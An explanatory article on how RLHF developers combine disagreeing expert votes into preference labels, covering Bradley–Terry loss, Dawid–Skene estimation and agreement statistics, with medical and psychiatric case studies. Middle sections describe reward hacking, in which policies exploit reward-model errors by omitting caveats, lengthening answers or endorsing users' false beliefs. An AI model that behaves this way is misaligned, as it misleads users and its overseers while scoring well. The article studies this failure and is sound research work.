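# Combining the judgments of small expert panels that disagree, and what reward models learn from the result

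## How expert judgments become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments to shape how a large language model behaves. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Almost anyone can compare responses to everyday requests, but questions about chemotherapy or contract law need specialists. For these, developers usually hire a panel of a few experts, most often three to five, who independently judge the same item. Panel members often disagree, and someone has to decide how to handle this before training can start.

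*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. Human annotators rank responses. Where several annotators ranked the same responses, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then fits a reward model, which can score any response. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, called the policy, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Coyne adds that technical reports often give only a partial justification for the choices made at these steps, or none.

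A mistaken reward-model score can do damage in more than one place. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes developers using these scores to select fine-tuning data, train policies, and rank candidate answers to a user's question.

### Three physicians and a dosing question

Suppose a user asks what dose of an antibiotic to give a 78-year-old with mildly reduced kidney function. Answer A states the standard adult dose in one confident line. Answer B recommends a lower dose and asks for a recent kidney test. Three physicians compare the answers. Two prefer A and one prefers B, and the developer does not know who is right. Training uses preference labels, which usually record a single winner, so the developer has to combine the three votes into one label.

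When two of three physicians prefer A, majority vote records A as the winner and discards the dissent. Reliability weighting weights each vote by an estimate of how often that physician is right, so a more reliable dissenter can outweigh two less reliable colleagues. The Dawid–Skene model makes these estimates from the votes alone. In adjudication, a senior reviewer decides, or the three physicians hold a structured discussion, and the outcome becomes the label. A soft label records the split as a 0.67 probability that A is better.

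Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe majority vote as the standard practice.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

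P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding 100 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

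To fit the scores, the developer takes many labelled pairs and minimises the average of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is 0.13 when the winner leads by two points, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the winner trails by two points, so training moves the scores most on pairs that the reward model currently ranks in the wrong order. This is logistic regression on score differences. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts from a 72-billion-parameter language model, adds a linear layer that outputs one number, and trains for one pass over the human preference pairs. Longer training brought no improvement.

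The same loss has a more general form, which shows where a soft label would enter. Let y be the label, with 1 for "A is better" and 0 for "B is better", and let P be the reward model's probability that A beats B:

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

*PrefMoE* (2026) uses this form with a third value, 0.5, for ties, but the form also allows 0.67. On the dosing pair, majority vote sets y to 1, and the loss keeps falling however large A's lead becomes. With y at 0.67, the loss is lowest when A leads by about 0.7 points. Majority vote also produces the same entry for a two-to-one split as for a unanimous panel, so the reward model cannot distinguish them.

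Keeping every vote may not fix this. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on two general-purpose datasets, once on combined labels and once on individual votes. Either way, the models' predicted preferences on pairs that split the annotators looked much like those on pairs where the annotators agreed.

### Slips, systematic errors and different standards

The two-to-one vote on the dosing question could have come about in three ways, and the count looks the same in each.

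One physician may have made a random slip, for instance by misreading the kidney value in the prompt. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) attributes this kind of noise to fatigue, misunderstanding or inattention. Slips are probably more common when the answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses this assumption for its simulated annotators, whose chance of a correct label is the sigmoid of the quality gap. At the default setting, a gap of one point yields 73% correct labels and a gap of three points yields 95%. The paper takes this assumption from psychology, and nobody measured it on physicians.

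The two physicians who chose A may instead have made a systematic error, which they would repeat the next day even if fully rested. Perhaps both learned from the same outdated dosing table, or both favor a confident tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the second possibility, that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Experts may also disagree because they hold different standards of what is good. Three physicians could agree on the safe dose range and still differ over whether a short answer to a colleague should include a caveat about the kidneys. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) formally separates such differences from slips. It gives each annotator a personal utility for every response, which reflects their standards, and adds a random disturbance at each comparison, which accounts for slips. The usual pipeline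 pools all the votes and fits one score to them, even though the annotators may be judging different things.

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 comparisons with three to five annotators each. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, by hand, allowing several causes per item. Differing tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement came from individual preference rather than annotator mistakes. However, the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, and the prompts were general requests, such as recipes and gift advice, which leave more room for taste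 than drug doses do.

In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety evaluation of language models that advise on cancer treatment, two oncologists labeled 50 cases. One matched the reference labels on all 50, the other on 34. The second oncologist matched 19 of the 20 cases with the reference label "unsupported" but only one of the ten with "insufficient information". Random slips would not cluster like that, which points to some structure in the disagreement. *OpenMTB-Audit* suggests that the second oncologist may have followed preferred clinical practice instead of the strict definitions the labels required. That would mean the oncologist was applying a different standard, but with only one dissenting expert, a systematic error would look much the same.

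The cause of the disagreement affects what the developer should want from the votes. Coyne argues that a single winner can be defensible when annotators supply evidence about a fact, since enough independent judges tend to converge on the truth, but that when they supply evidence about a community's standards, the developer should estimate the spread of opinion. The dosing pair involves both, because whether the dose is safe is a fact and how much caution to write out is a standard. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, which here would mean asking the physicians one question about the dose and another about the presentation.

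### Why recognisable mistakes matter more

Suppose physicians accidentally record the opposite of their judgment in one comparison in ten, regardless of what the answers look like. A response that should win 90% of comparisons then wins 82%. The fitted score gap shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.5, but it still favours the right response. Such errors weaken the signal but don't bias it towards any particular kind of answer.

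Suppose that physicians tend to prefer a confident one-line answer about a dose even when adjusting the dose for kidney function matters. Their mistakes then all favor answers with an assured tone, no caveat and no request for a test. A reward model can detect these features, and it learns to reward them because doing so lowers the training loss.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that if a fraction f of annotations shifts the preference probability by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, and collecting more annotations of the same kind does not reduce that shift. If one annotation in five shifts the probability by 15 percentage points, an even pair moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and the reward model scores the favoured response about 0.12 points higher. That difference is tiny on one pair, but it recurs on every similar pair. The paper is about the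 effect of stress on annotators, which it offers as a hypothesis without direct evidence, but the arithmetic applies to any consistent shift.

An exploitable error is a mistake in the reward model that gives high scores to a recognisable kind of bad response, so that optimisation produces more of it. For example, if the reward model favours responses that omit caveats, the policy can raise its score on thousands of prompts by omitting them. This leads to reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. A mislabelled pair that has nothing in common with other pairs doesn't have this effect, because the policy can't learn a general behaviour from it.

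Response length is the best-known case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match about 57% of human labels in two large preference datasets, compared with 50% for choosing at random. RLHF greatly amplifies this slight skew. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how policies write longer answers because length reliably raises the score, whether or not the answers become more helpful or accurate.

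Agreement with the user behaves similarly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that a reward model can learn to prefer agreement over correction only from pairs in which one response endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They wrote false beliefs into factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score, and selecting responses by score then increased agreement on those prompts. By the same reasoning, a panel in the dosing case that mislabels pairs comparing a confident unadjusted dose with a cautious adjusted one could teach the reward model to prefer the unadjusted dose, even if the panel is right on nearly everything else.

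Random labeling errors can also do harm. In simulated control tasks, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that noisy preferences could leave the reward model's test accuracy high while the policy's performance fell sharply. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy trained on the reward model will perform.

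### Why panels stay small

Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, advertises 110 to 250 dollars an hour for physicians, while AI trainers in general average 31 dollars, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. If one comparison takes ten minutes, three physicians cost 55 to 125 dollars per pair. A dataset of 10,000 pairs, the size of MultiPref, would then cost 550,000 to 1.25 million dollars in fees alone, compared with about 155,000 dollars for three average trainers.

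Experts are also scarce. Mercor's chief executive says the labs want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, though he has a commercial interest in that figure. Many of these experts have other jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a pediatric hospitalist who logs ten hours a week. Medical benchmarks face similar limits. *WHBench* (2026), a test of language models on women's health, collected answers from four to six experts per question.

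Methods built for large crowds may not work for small panels. Coyne quotes Anthropic researchers who, in 2022, hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking of individual labels. That hope is reasonable with many independent judges. If each judge independently errs one time in five, a majority vote is wrong about 1% of the time with eleven judges and about 10% of the time with three.

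Reliability weighting faces a different shortage, since it needs enough judgments from each expert to tell good experts from poor ones. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had eight physicians re-label 50 clinical cases, with two ratings on 43 cases and three on the other seven, or about 13 cases per physician. A physician who errs on one case in ten has roughly a one-in-four chance of making no mistakes in 13 cases and therefore looking perfect. Each case required eight separate tags, which helps somewhat, but a physician who misunderstands a case is likely to get several of its tags wrong.

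## What measurements of expert panels show

Two experts who label at random will still agree some of the time, so a raw agreement rate is hard to interpret on its own. In HealthBench, OpenAI's dataset of physician judgments on chatbot answers about health, physicians check whether an answer meets a given criterion, and they mark "met" 77% of the time. Two physicians who marked "met" at random at that rate would agree on 65% of items (0.77² + 0.23²).

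### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far a pair of experts gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Almost all cases had exactly two graders, so the physicians agreed about 77.5% of the time. Kappa is roughly 0.36, which means agreement was about a third of the way from chance to unanimity.

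Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for panels of any size. It copes with missing ratings and with ordered scales, on which a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5:

alpha = 1 − (average disagreement on the same item) / (average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset)

Alpha is 1 when the experts always agree, and 0 when two ratings of the same item are no closer than two ratings picked at random from all the ratings. It can fall below zero even when the experts don't judge the items in opposite ways. Suppose two experts give every response a 4 and a third gives every response a 2. Two of the three pairs of experts disagree on every response, but only four in nine pairs picked from all the ratings differ. Alpha is then −0.5, although no expert ranked any response above another.

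For ratings on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses:

ICC = response variance / (response variance + severity variance + remaining variance)

Severity variance is the variation in scores that arises because some experts are consistently stricter than others. ICC(2,1), the version of the intraclass correlation that includes this variance, is lower when experts differ in strictness, even if they all rank the responses identically. Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

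The ICC also depends on which responses the experts saw. If disagreement contributes a variance of 0.5, equally careful experts would have an ICC of 0.75 on responses whose quality has a variance of 1.5, but only 0.33 on a more uniform set with a variance of 0.25.

Agreement statistics such as kappa and alpha do not measure accuracy. Reversing every label in a dataset, so that "met" becomes "not met" and vice versa, would leave both unchanged. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, three physicians who rely on the same outdated dosing table will agree on the doses it gets wrong.

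In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked lay raters and clinically trained raters to check chatbot replies to distressed users for "endorsement", meaning agreement with the user's account of the causes or of who was in the wrong. The lay majority missed 40% of the endorsing replies that both clinically trained raters had identified. Because the benchmark is agreement between two experts, the true miss rate could be higher or lower.

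### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) studied a panel of the size that developers typically hire. The researchers wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. Four language models answered each prompt, giving 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

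The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes in a calibration session, where they went through the scales and discussed practice ratings. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written which response.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Alpha | Mean rating: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
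| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

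The single-rater ICCs are all poor by the usual guideline. The disagreement looks milder in scale units, where a typical rating was about half a point from the average of the three. The ICCs can still be low because most responses scored fairly well, so scores varied little between responses.

Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement on each kind of risk by the average distance of the ratings from the panel's mean. Disagreement was highest for responses that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602), followed by suicidal ideation (0.598), self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). It was lowest for responses to users with ADHD (0.461). According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm drew more disagreement than every other category, but hallucinations scored higher than both. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD,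 0.137 points on a five-point scale, was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but some gap is likely anyway between a category near the top of ten and the one at the bottom.

#### Which way the harm scales run

The paper's rubric and results section are inconsistent about which end of the two harm scales means more harm. In the rubric, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. A likelihood score of 1 means that the user will almost certainly act on harmful content, and a 5 means that there is no harmful content. In the results section, higher scores mean more harm, and the paper concludes from this that Rater C, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the responses as the most dangerous.

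The harm scores almost certainly run in the direction the rubric gives, with 5 as the best score. The psychiatrists had the rubric's wording on screen while they rated. If higher scores meant more harm, average severity scores of 3.9 to 4.7 would mean that the panel saw a risk of serious injury or death in response after response from mainstream chatbots. The paper also calculates Rater C's overall average, 3.64, by combining the harm scores with the others without reversing them, which only makes sense if 5 is the best score on every factor.

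With the scales read this way, Rater C judged the responses less harmful than the other two raters did, but gave them the lowest marks for boundaries and empathy. The paper's description of one expert as uniformly negative about AI responses therefore no longer holds.

#### What the psychiatrists said

In 45- to 60-minute interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A first checked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold response as a failure. Rater C stressed that advice suited to one cultural community may be wrong for another.

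The boundaries factor produced the widest gap. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained that a response deserved a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, but part of it may come from the rubric. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role, which favours Rater C's reading. A score of 2 combines a missing disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so no level fits a response well if it has neither a disclaimer nor a diagnosis. Coyne's advice to split annotation into separate dimensions would help, because raters could judge whether the response discloses that it comes from an AI separately from whether it oversteps. Whether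 a chatbot *should* disclose this every time would still be a question of standards, which the developer could settle by policy.

The interviews also came after the ratings, and experts' accounts of their own reasoning can mislead. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the information used to adjust the model made its predictions worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or may rationalise their decisions afterwards. Their result comes from one small model and one editing technique, but it is a reason to doubt that the three psychiatrists' philosophies fully explain their scores.

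### Whether more experts would help

In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari says that averaging the scores of experts who disagree doesn't reach the ground truth, whether there are 3, 10 or 1,000 experts. The study's numbers allow a partial test of this claim.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

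R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With all eight factors pooled, the single-rater ICC was 0.269. For three raters the formula gives 0.525, which matches the paper. About nine raters would be needed to reach 0.75, and a thousand would reach 0.997. For boundaries alone, with an ICC of 0.087, the panel would need 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75.

These panel sizes are probably a little too small. The pooled figure seems to include differences between factors, such as generally high harm scores and low boundary scores, as real variation between items. The eight separate ICCs average 0.21, which would require twelve raters instead of nine.

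More experts would make the average much more repeatable, meaning that another panel of the same size from the same profession would produce similar scores. Averaging also removes random slips, but not shared mistakes. Where experts' standards differ, the average approaches the mean opinion of the profession, which may be nobody's view. Jafari's objection therefore holds for shared mistakes and differing standards, but it doesn't show that the number of experts makes no difference.

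Stanford HAI also reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. The split could equally mean that psychiatrists have different standards or that the responses they judged were borderline. The article doesn't include the questions or the counts.

#### Severity cancels in a comparison

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and the psychiatrists gave ratings. This matters because a comparison removes one whole kind of disagreement. Suppose an expert's rating of a response is

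rating = quality + severity + noise

where severity is a constant for that expert, negative for a strict one. When the same expert compares A with B, the difference is

(quality of A + severity) − (quality of B + severity) = quality of A − quality of B

plus noise. Rater C's average on boundaries was 1.69 points below Rater A's, and a gap of that kind has no effect on which response either of them would prefer. The same holds if an expert is strict on one factor and lenient on another, as long as the strictness is constant within each factor.

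A difference in strictness could explain much of the paper's evidence for "systematic" disagreement. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, as one would expect if C were simply stricter. The negative alpha on boundaries could arise the same way, as the example with constant ratings of 4 and 2 showed. The paper also notes that when Rater A gave a 4 for boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so A's rating made almost no difference.

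If Rater C gives a 2 to 92% of responses, about 85% of randomly chosen pairs will be tied at 2, and the scores can't be used to tell which response is better. Asking Rater C to compare the two directly might reveal a preference that the scores don't show.

#### Differing standards do not cancel

Suppose response X is one point warmer than response Y, while Y is one point better at stating the limits of an AI. One expert gives warmth a weight of 0.8 and limits a weight of 0.2, and so prefers X by 0.6 points. Another uses the opposite weights and prefers Y by 0.6 points. Correcting for how strictly each expert scores will not remove this disagreement, because they value different things.

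The psychiatrists showed some signs of this. The correlation between empathy and boundary scores was 0.90 for Rater A's colleague Rater B, 0.40 for Rater A, and 0.05 for Rater C, whose boundary scores barely varied, which tends to keep a correlation low. The study did not ask the experts to compare responses directly, so its best evidence that they would disagree about which response is better comes from these correlations and the interviews.

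When standards differ, the panel's majority depends partly on who happened to join it. If 60% of a profession prefer Y and 40% prefer X, a randomly chosen panel of three will vote for X about 35% of the time. With nine experts, this falls to 27%. A larger panel reflects the profession's opinion more reliably, but the developer still has to decide whether that opinion is the right target.

### Physicians and other professionals

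The HealthBench physicians disagreed differently from the psychiatrists. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 "met" or "not met" judgments by 186 physicians. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the particular case, including how individual physicians reacted to it. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

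Differences in general strictness were prominent among the three psychiatrists but hardly mattered among the physicians. Finding a few unusually harsh or lenient graders is therefore unlikely to fix medical labels. The physicians may still have differed in accuracy, because two people can pass the same share of answers while making mistakes on different ones.

Some of the disagreement came from missing information. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases whose prompts lacked context or were ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. They split on 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as the lower rate. In the dosing example from the first section, giving the physicians the patient's latest kidney test may therefore help more than hiring another physician. The effect is limited, though, since these categories explained only about 3%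 of the variation in disagreement.

Outside medicine, professionals from 44 occupations compared work produced by AI models with work produced by human experts in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The tasks included legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when one grader picked a winner and the other called a tie, and without correcting for chance.

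Without ties, two graders guessing evenly would agree 50% of the time, which would put the chance-corrected figure at 0.42. If each grader randomly preferred the human's work three times in four, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, and the corrected figure would be 0.22. Patwardhan and colleagues say the usual statistics apply less directly because their scores are ordered (loss, tie, win), but they could have used Krippendorff's alpha, which was designed to handle ordered scores.

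These rates also give a rough estimate of how often a panel of three would split. With two possible labels, two of the three pairs in a split panel disagree, so panels split 1.5 times as often as pairs disagree. About 34% of panels would split at the HealthBench rate and, ignoring ties, about 44% at the GDPval rate. A developer with 10,000 comparisons could expect to settle disputes on several thousand of them.

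Agreement also varies with the model whose answers the experts are judging. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical questions, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about whether responses met set criteria. About 6% of cases fell below a low-agreement threshold for the three models with the highest agreement, compared with over 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Patwardhan and colleagues found agreement highest on weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. The psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries was greatest for GPT-5's responses.

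This complicates reward modelling because training changes the policy. A developer who measures a panel's agreement on early responses may find that it is lower on later, better ones, where the reward model has to make finer distinctions.

### Experts who contradict themselves

Experts disagree partly because each of them would sometimes rate the same response differently a second time. Neither the psychiatrist study nor HealthBench could measure how much this contributes, because no one in either rated the same response twice.

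Lin and colleagues asked their business experts to re-score some proposals about three months later. Of the scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. They don't report how many proposals the experts re-scored. All three percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. The result shows that experts can change their minds, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

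Borgohain and Mariathas cite a better-known study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas speculate that similar inconsistency could account for 20–40% of the unexplained variation in HealthBench, but diagnosing a biopsy is a different task from grading a chatbot.

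The largest body of data comes from non-specialists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and some rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

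When Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Raters who were more consistent than the median scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, so inconsistency in this dataset was not just noise around the same mean.

This doesn't establish that the filtered labels are better. The researchers had no independent record of which prompts were harmful, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. There may also be a ceiling effect, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves and will look both consistent and severe. If so, filtering by consistency would partly select people who rate everything as harmful. The comparison also rests on only seven pairs of similar prompts, and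 specialists judging their own field may be more consistent.

A developer can measure how much disagreement comes from random slips by giving each expert some comparisons twice, well apart in time. An expert who slips at random on 10% of comparisons will make the same choice both times 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Ignoring ties, slips alone could explain GDPval's 70.8% agreement only if every grader slipped on about 18% of comparisons, and then graders would also match their own earlier choices only about 71% of the time. If they matched themselves much more often than that, the rest of the disagreement would have to come from lasting differences between them. Retesting can't show whether those differences are errors or different standards.

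## Estimating each expert's reliability from the votes alone

Retesting shows how consistent an expert is, but to weight the votes, a developer needs to know how often each expert is right, and there is usually no answer key. Clinicians faced the same problem when they compiled patient records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers.

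### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

In their example, five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and placed the patient's health before surgery in one of four categories. Four of them rated each form once and the fifth rated each form three times, several weeks apart, which makes seven ratings per patient and 315 in total.

All seven ratings matched for only 16 of the 45 patients. The anaesthetist who rated each patient three times chose the same category every time for 32 patients.

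Dawid and Skene estimated the patients' true categories and the anaesthetists' error rates together. Their solution has 18 patients in category 1, 19 in category 2, five in category 3 and three in category 4. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to the same ratings and found that all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate and that their most common mistakes were one category off. "Accurate" here means close to the model's own estimates of the true categories, since the data include no independent diagnosis.

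### The likelihood

The Dawid–Skene model has two sets of unknowns. The first, π(k), is the share of items whose true label is k. The second, θ_j(k, l), is the probability that expert j reports label l when the true label is k. These probabilities form a confusion matrix for each expert.

The model assumes conditional independence, so once the true label is fixed, the probability of a set of votes is the product of the experts' separate probabilities. Since nobody knows the true label, the model adds up the possibilities. With three experts, and y_ij for expert j's vote on item i:

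P(votes on item i) = sum over k of [ π(k) × θ_1(k, y_i1) × θ_2(k, y_i2) × θ_3(k, y_i3) ]

Multiplying these probabilities over all items gives the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values of π and θ that make the observed votes most probable.

A confusion matrix can describe an expert who is good at recognising one label and poor at another. Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to the judgments of five dentists who checked dental X-rays for decay. By the model's estimates, four of the dentists recognised 90–99% of healthy teeth but only 41–71% of decayed ones. The fifth recognised 69% of healthy teeth and 91% of decayed ones, so a report of decay from this dentist raises the odds of decay only about threefold (0.91 / 0.31), while a report of a healthy tooth raises the odds that it is healthy nearly eightfold (0.69 / 0.09).

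If the developer shuffles the order of the responses, the preference labels "A is better" and "B is better" refer only to positions on a screen, and a confusion matrix over them can only reveal a habit of favouring the first or second answer. It is usually enough to give each expert a single accuracy, p, for both labels. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) call this the one-coin model in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. To detect an expert's preference for confident answers, the developer would have to recode the labels as "the confident answer is better" and "the cautious answer is better". The confusion matrix could then show that one physician chooses the confident answer too often, but it would not reveal a habit shared by the whole panel.

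### One good expert and two weaker ones

Suppose Expert 1 is right 90% of the time and Experts 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time. Before anyone votes, answers A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Expert 1 prefers B, and the other two prefer A.

If B is truly better, Expert 1 is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If A is truly better, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So the probability that B is better, given these votes, is

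0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80

Majority vote would record A as the winner and be wrong four times in five.

Adding up the votes gives the same result if each vote is weighted by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the expert's accuracy. Expert 1's weight is 2.20 and each colleague's is 0.41, so Expert 1's vote counts about as much as five and a half of theirs. The table shows every way this panel can vote.

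| Votes | Share of items | Probability that Expert 1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34% | 0.95 |
| Expert 1 and one colleague agree | 48% | 0.90 |
| Both colleagues outvote Expert 1 | 18% | 0.80 |

Majority vote is right on 79.2% of items and Expert 1 alone on 90%. Weighting the votes by accuracy also gives 90%, because the weighted vote always picks Expert 1's answer. Once the accuracies are known, the two colleagues' votes add nothing for a developer who wants a single winner. They do change soft labels, which give Expert 1's answer a probability of 0.95 if both colleagues agree with it, 0.90 if one does and 0.80 if neither does.

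The advantage disappears if the colleagues are better. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, when both colleagues vote against Expert 1, they are right 64% of the time, and majority vote is right 92.8% of the time, more often than any one expert. The colleagues' two votes outweigh Expert 1's once each colleague is right more than 75% of the time. On a panel of three competent physicians, reliability weighting and majority vote will often choose the same winner.

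### The two steps of the algorithm

The calculation above used known accuracies. To estimate them from the votes, Dawid and Skene used expectation–maximisation (EM). *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) presented EM as a general method for fitting models with missing data, which here are the true labels. EM starts from a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote. It estimates each expert's error rates by counting their mistakes against those labels, then uses the error rates to re-estimate the labels with the kind of calculation shown above, and repeats both steps.

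**Expectation step.** For every item, calculate the probability q_i(k) that its true label is k, using the current error rates:

q_i(k) = π(k) × θ_1(k, y_i1) × θ_2(k, y_i2) × θ_3(k, y_i3) / (the same product summed over all labels)

This is the calculation that gave 0.80.

**Maximisation step.** Update the error rates by counting, with each item weighted by its probability:

θ_j(k, l) = (sum of q_i(k) over items where expert j reported l) / (sum of q_i(k) over all items that expert j judged)

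π(k) = average of q_i(k) over all items

In a university lecture, *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, Zhao (2026) works through the second step for people labelling the sentiment of texts. Five texts have probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.93, 0.05 and 0.90 of being truly positive, which add up to 2.78. One expert called the second, third and fifth texts positive, and their probabilities add up to 2.63. The expert's estimated chance of recognising a positive text is therefore 2.63 / 2.78, or 0.95.

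Dempster and colleagues proved that the likelihood never falls from one round of EM to the next. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that EM may still converge to a local maximum that isn't the best solution overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

The table shows how slowly EM can converge for a panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. It assumes unlimited items, equal priors and a start from majority vote.

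| Round | Estimate for Expert 1 | Estimate for each colleague | Probability that Expert 1 is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

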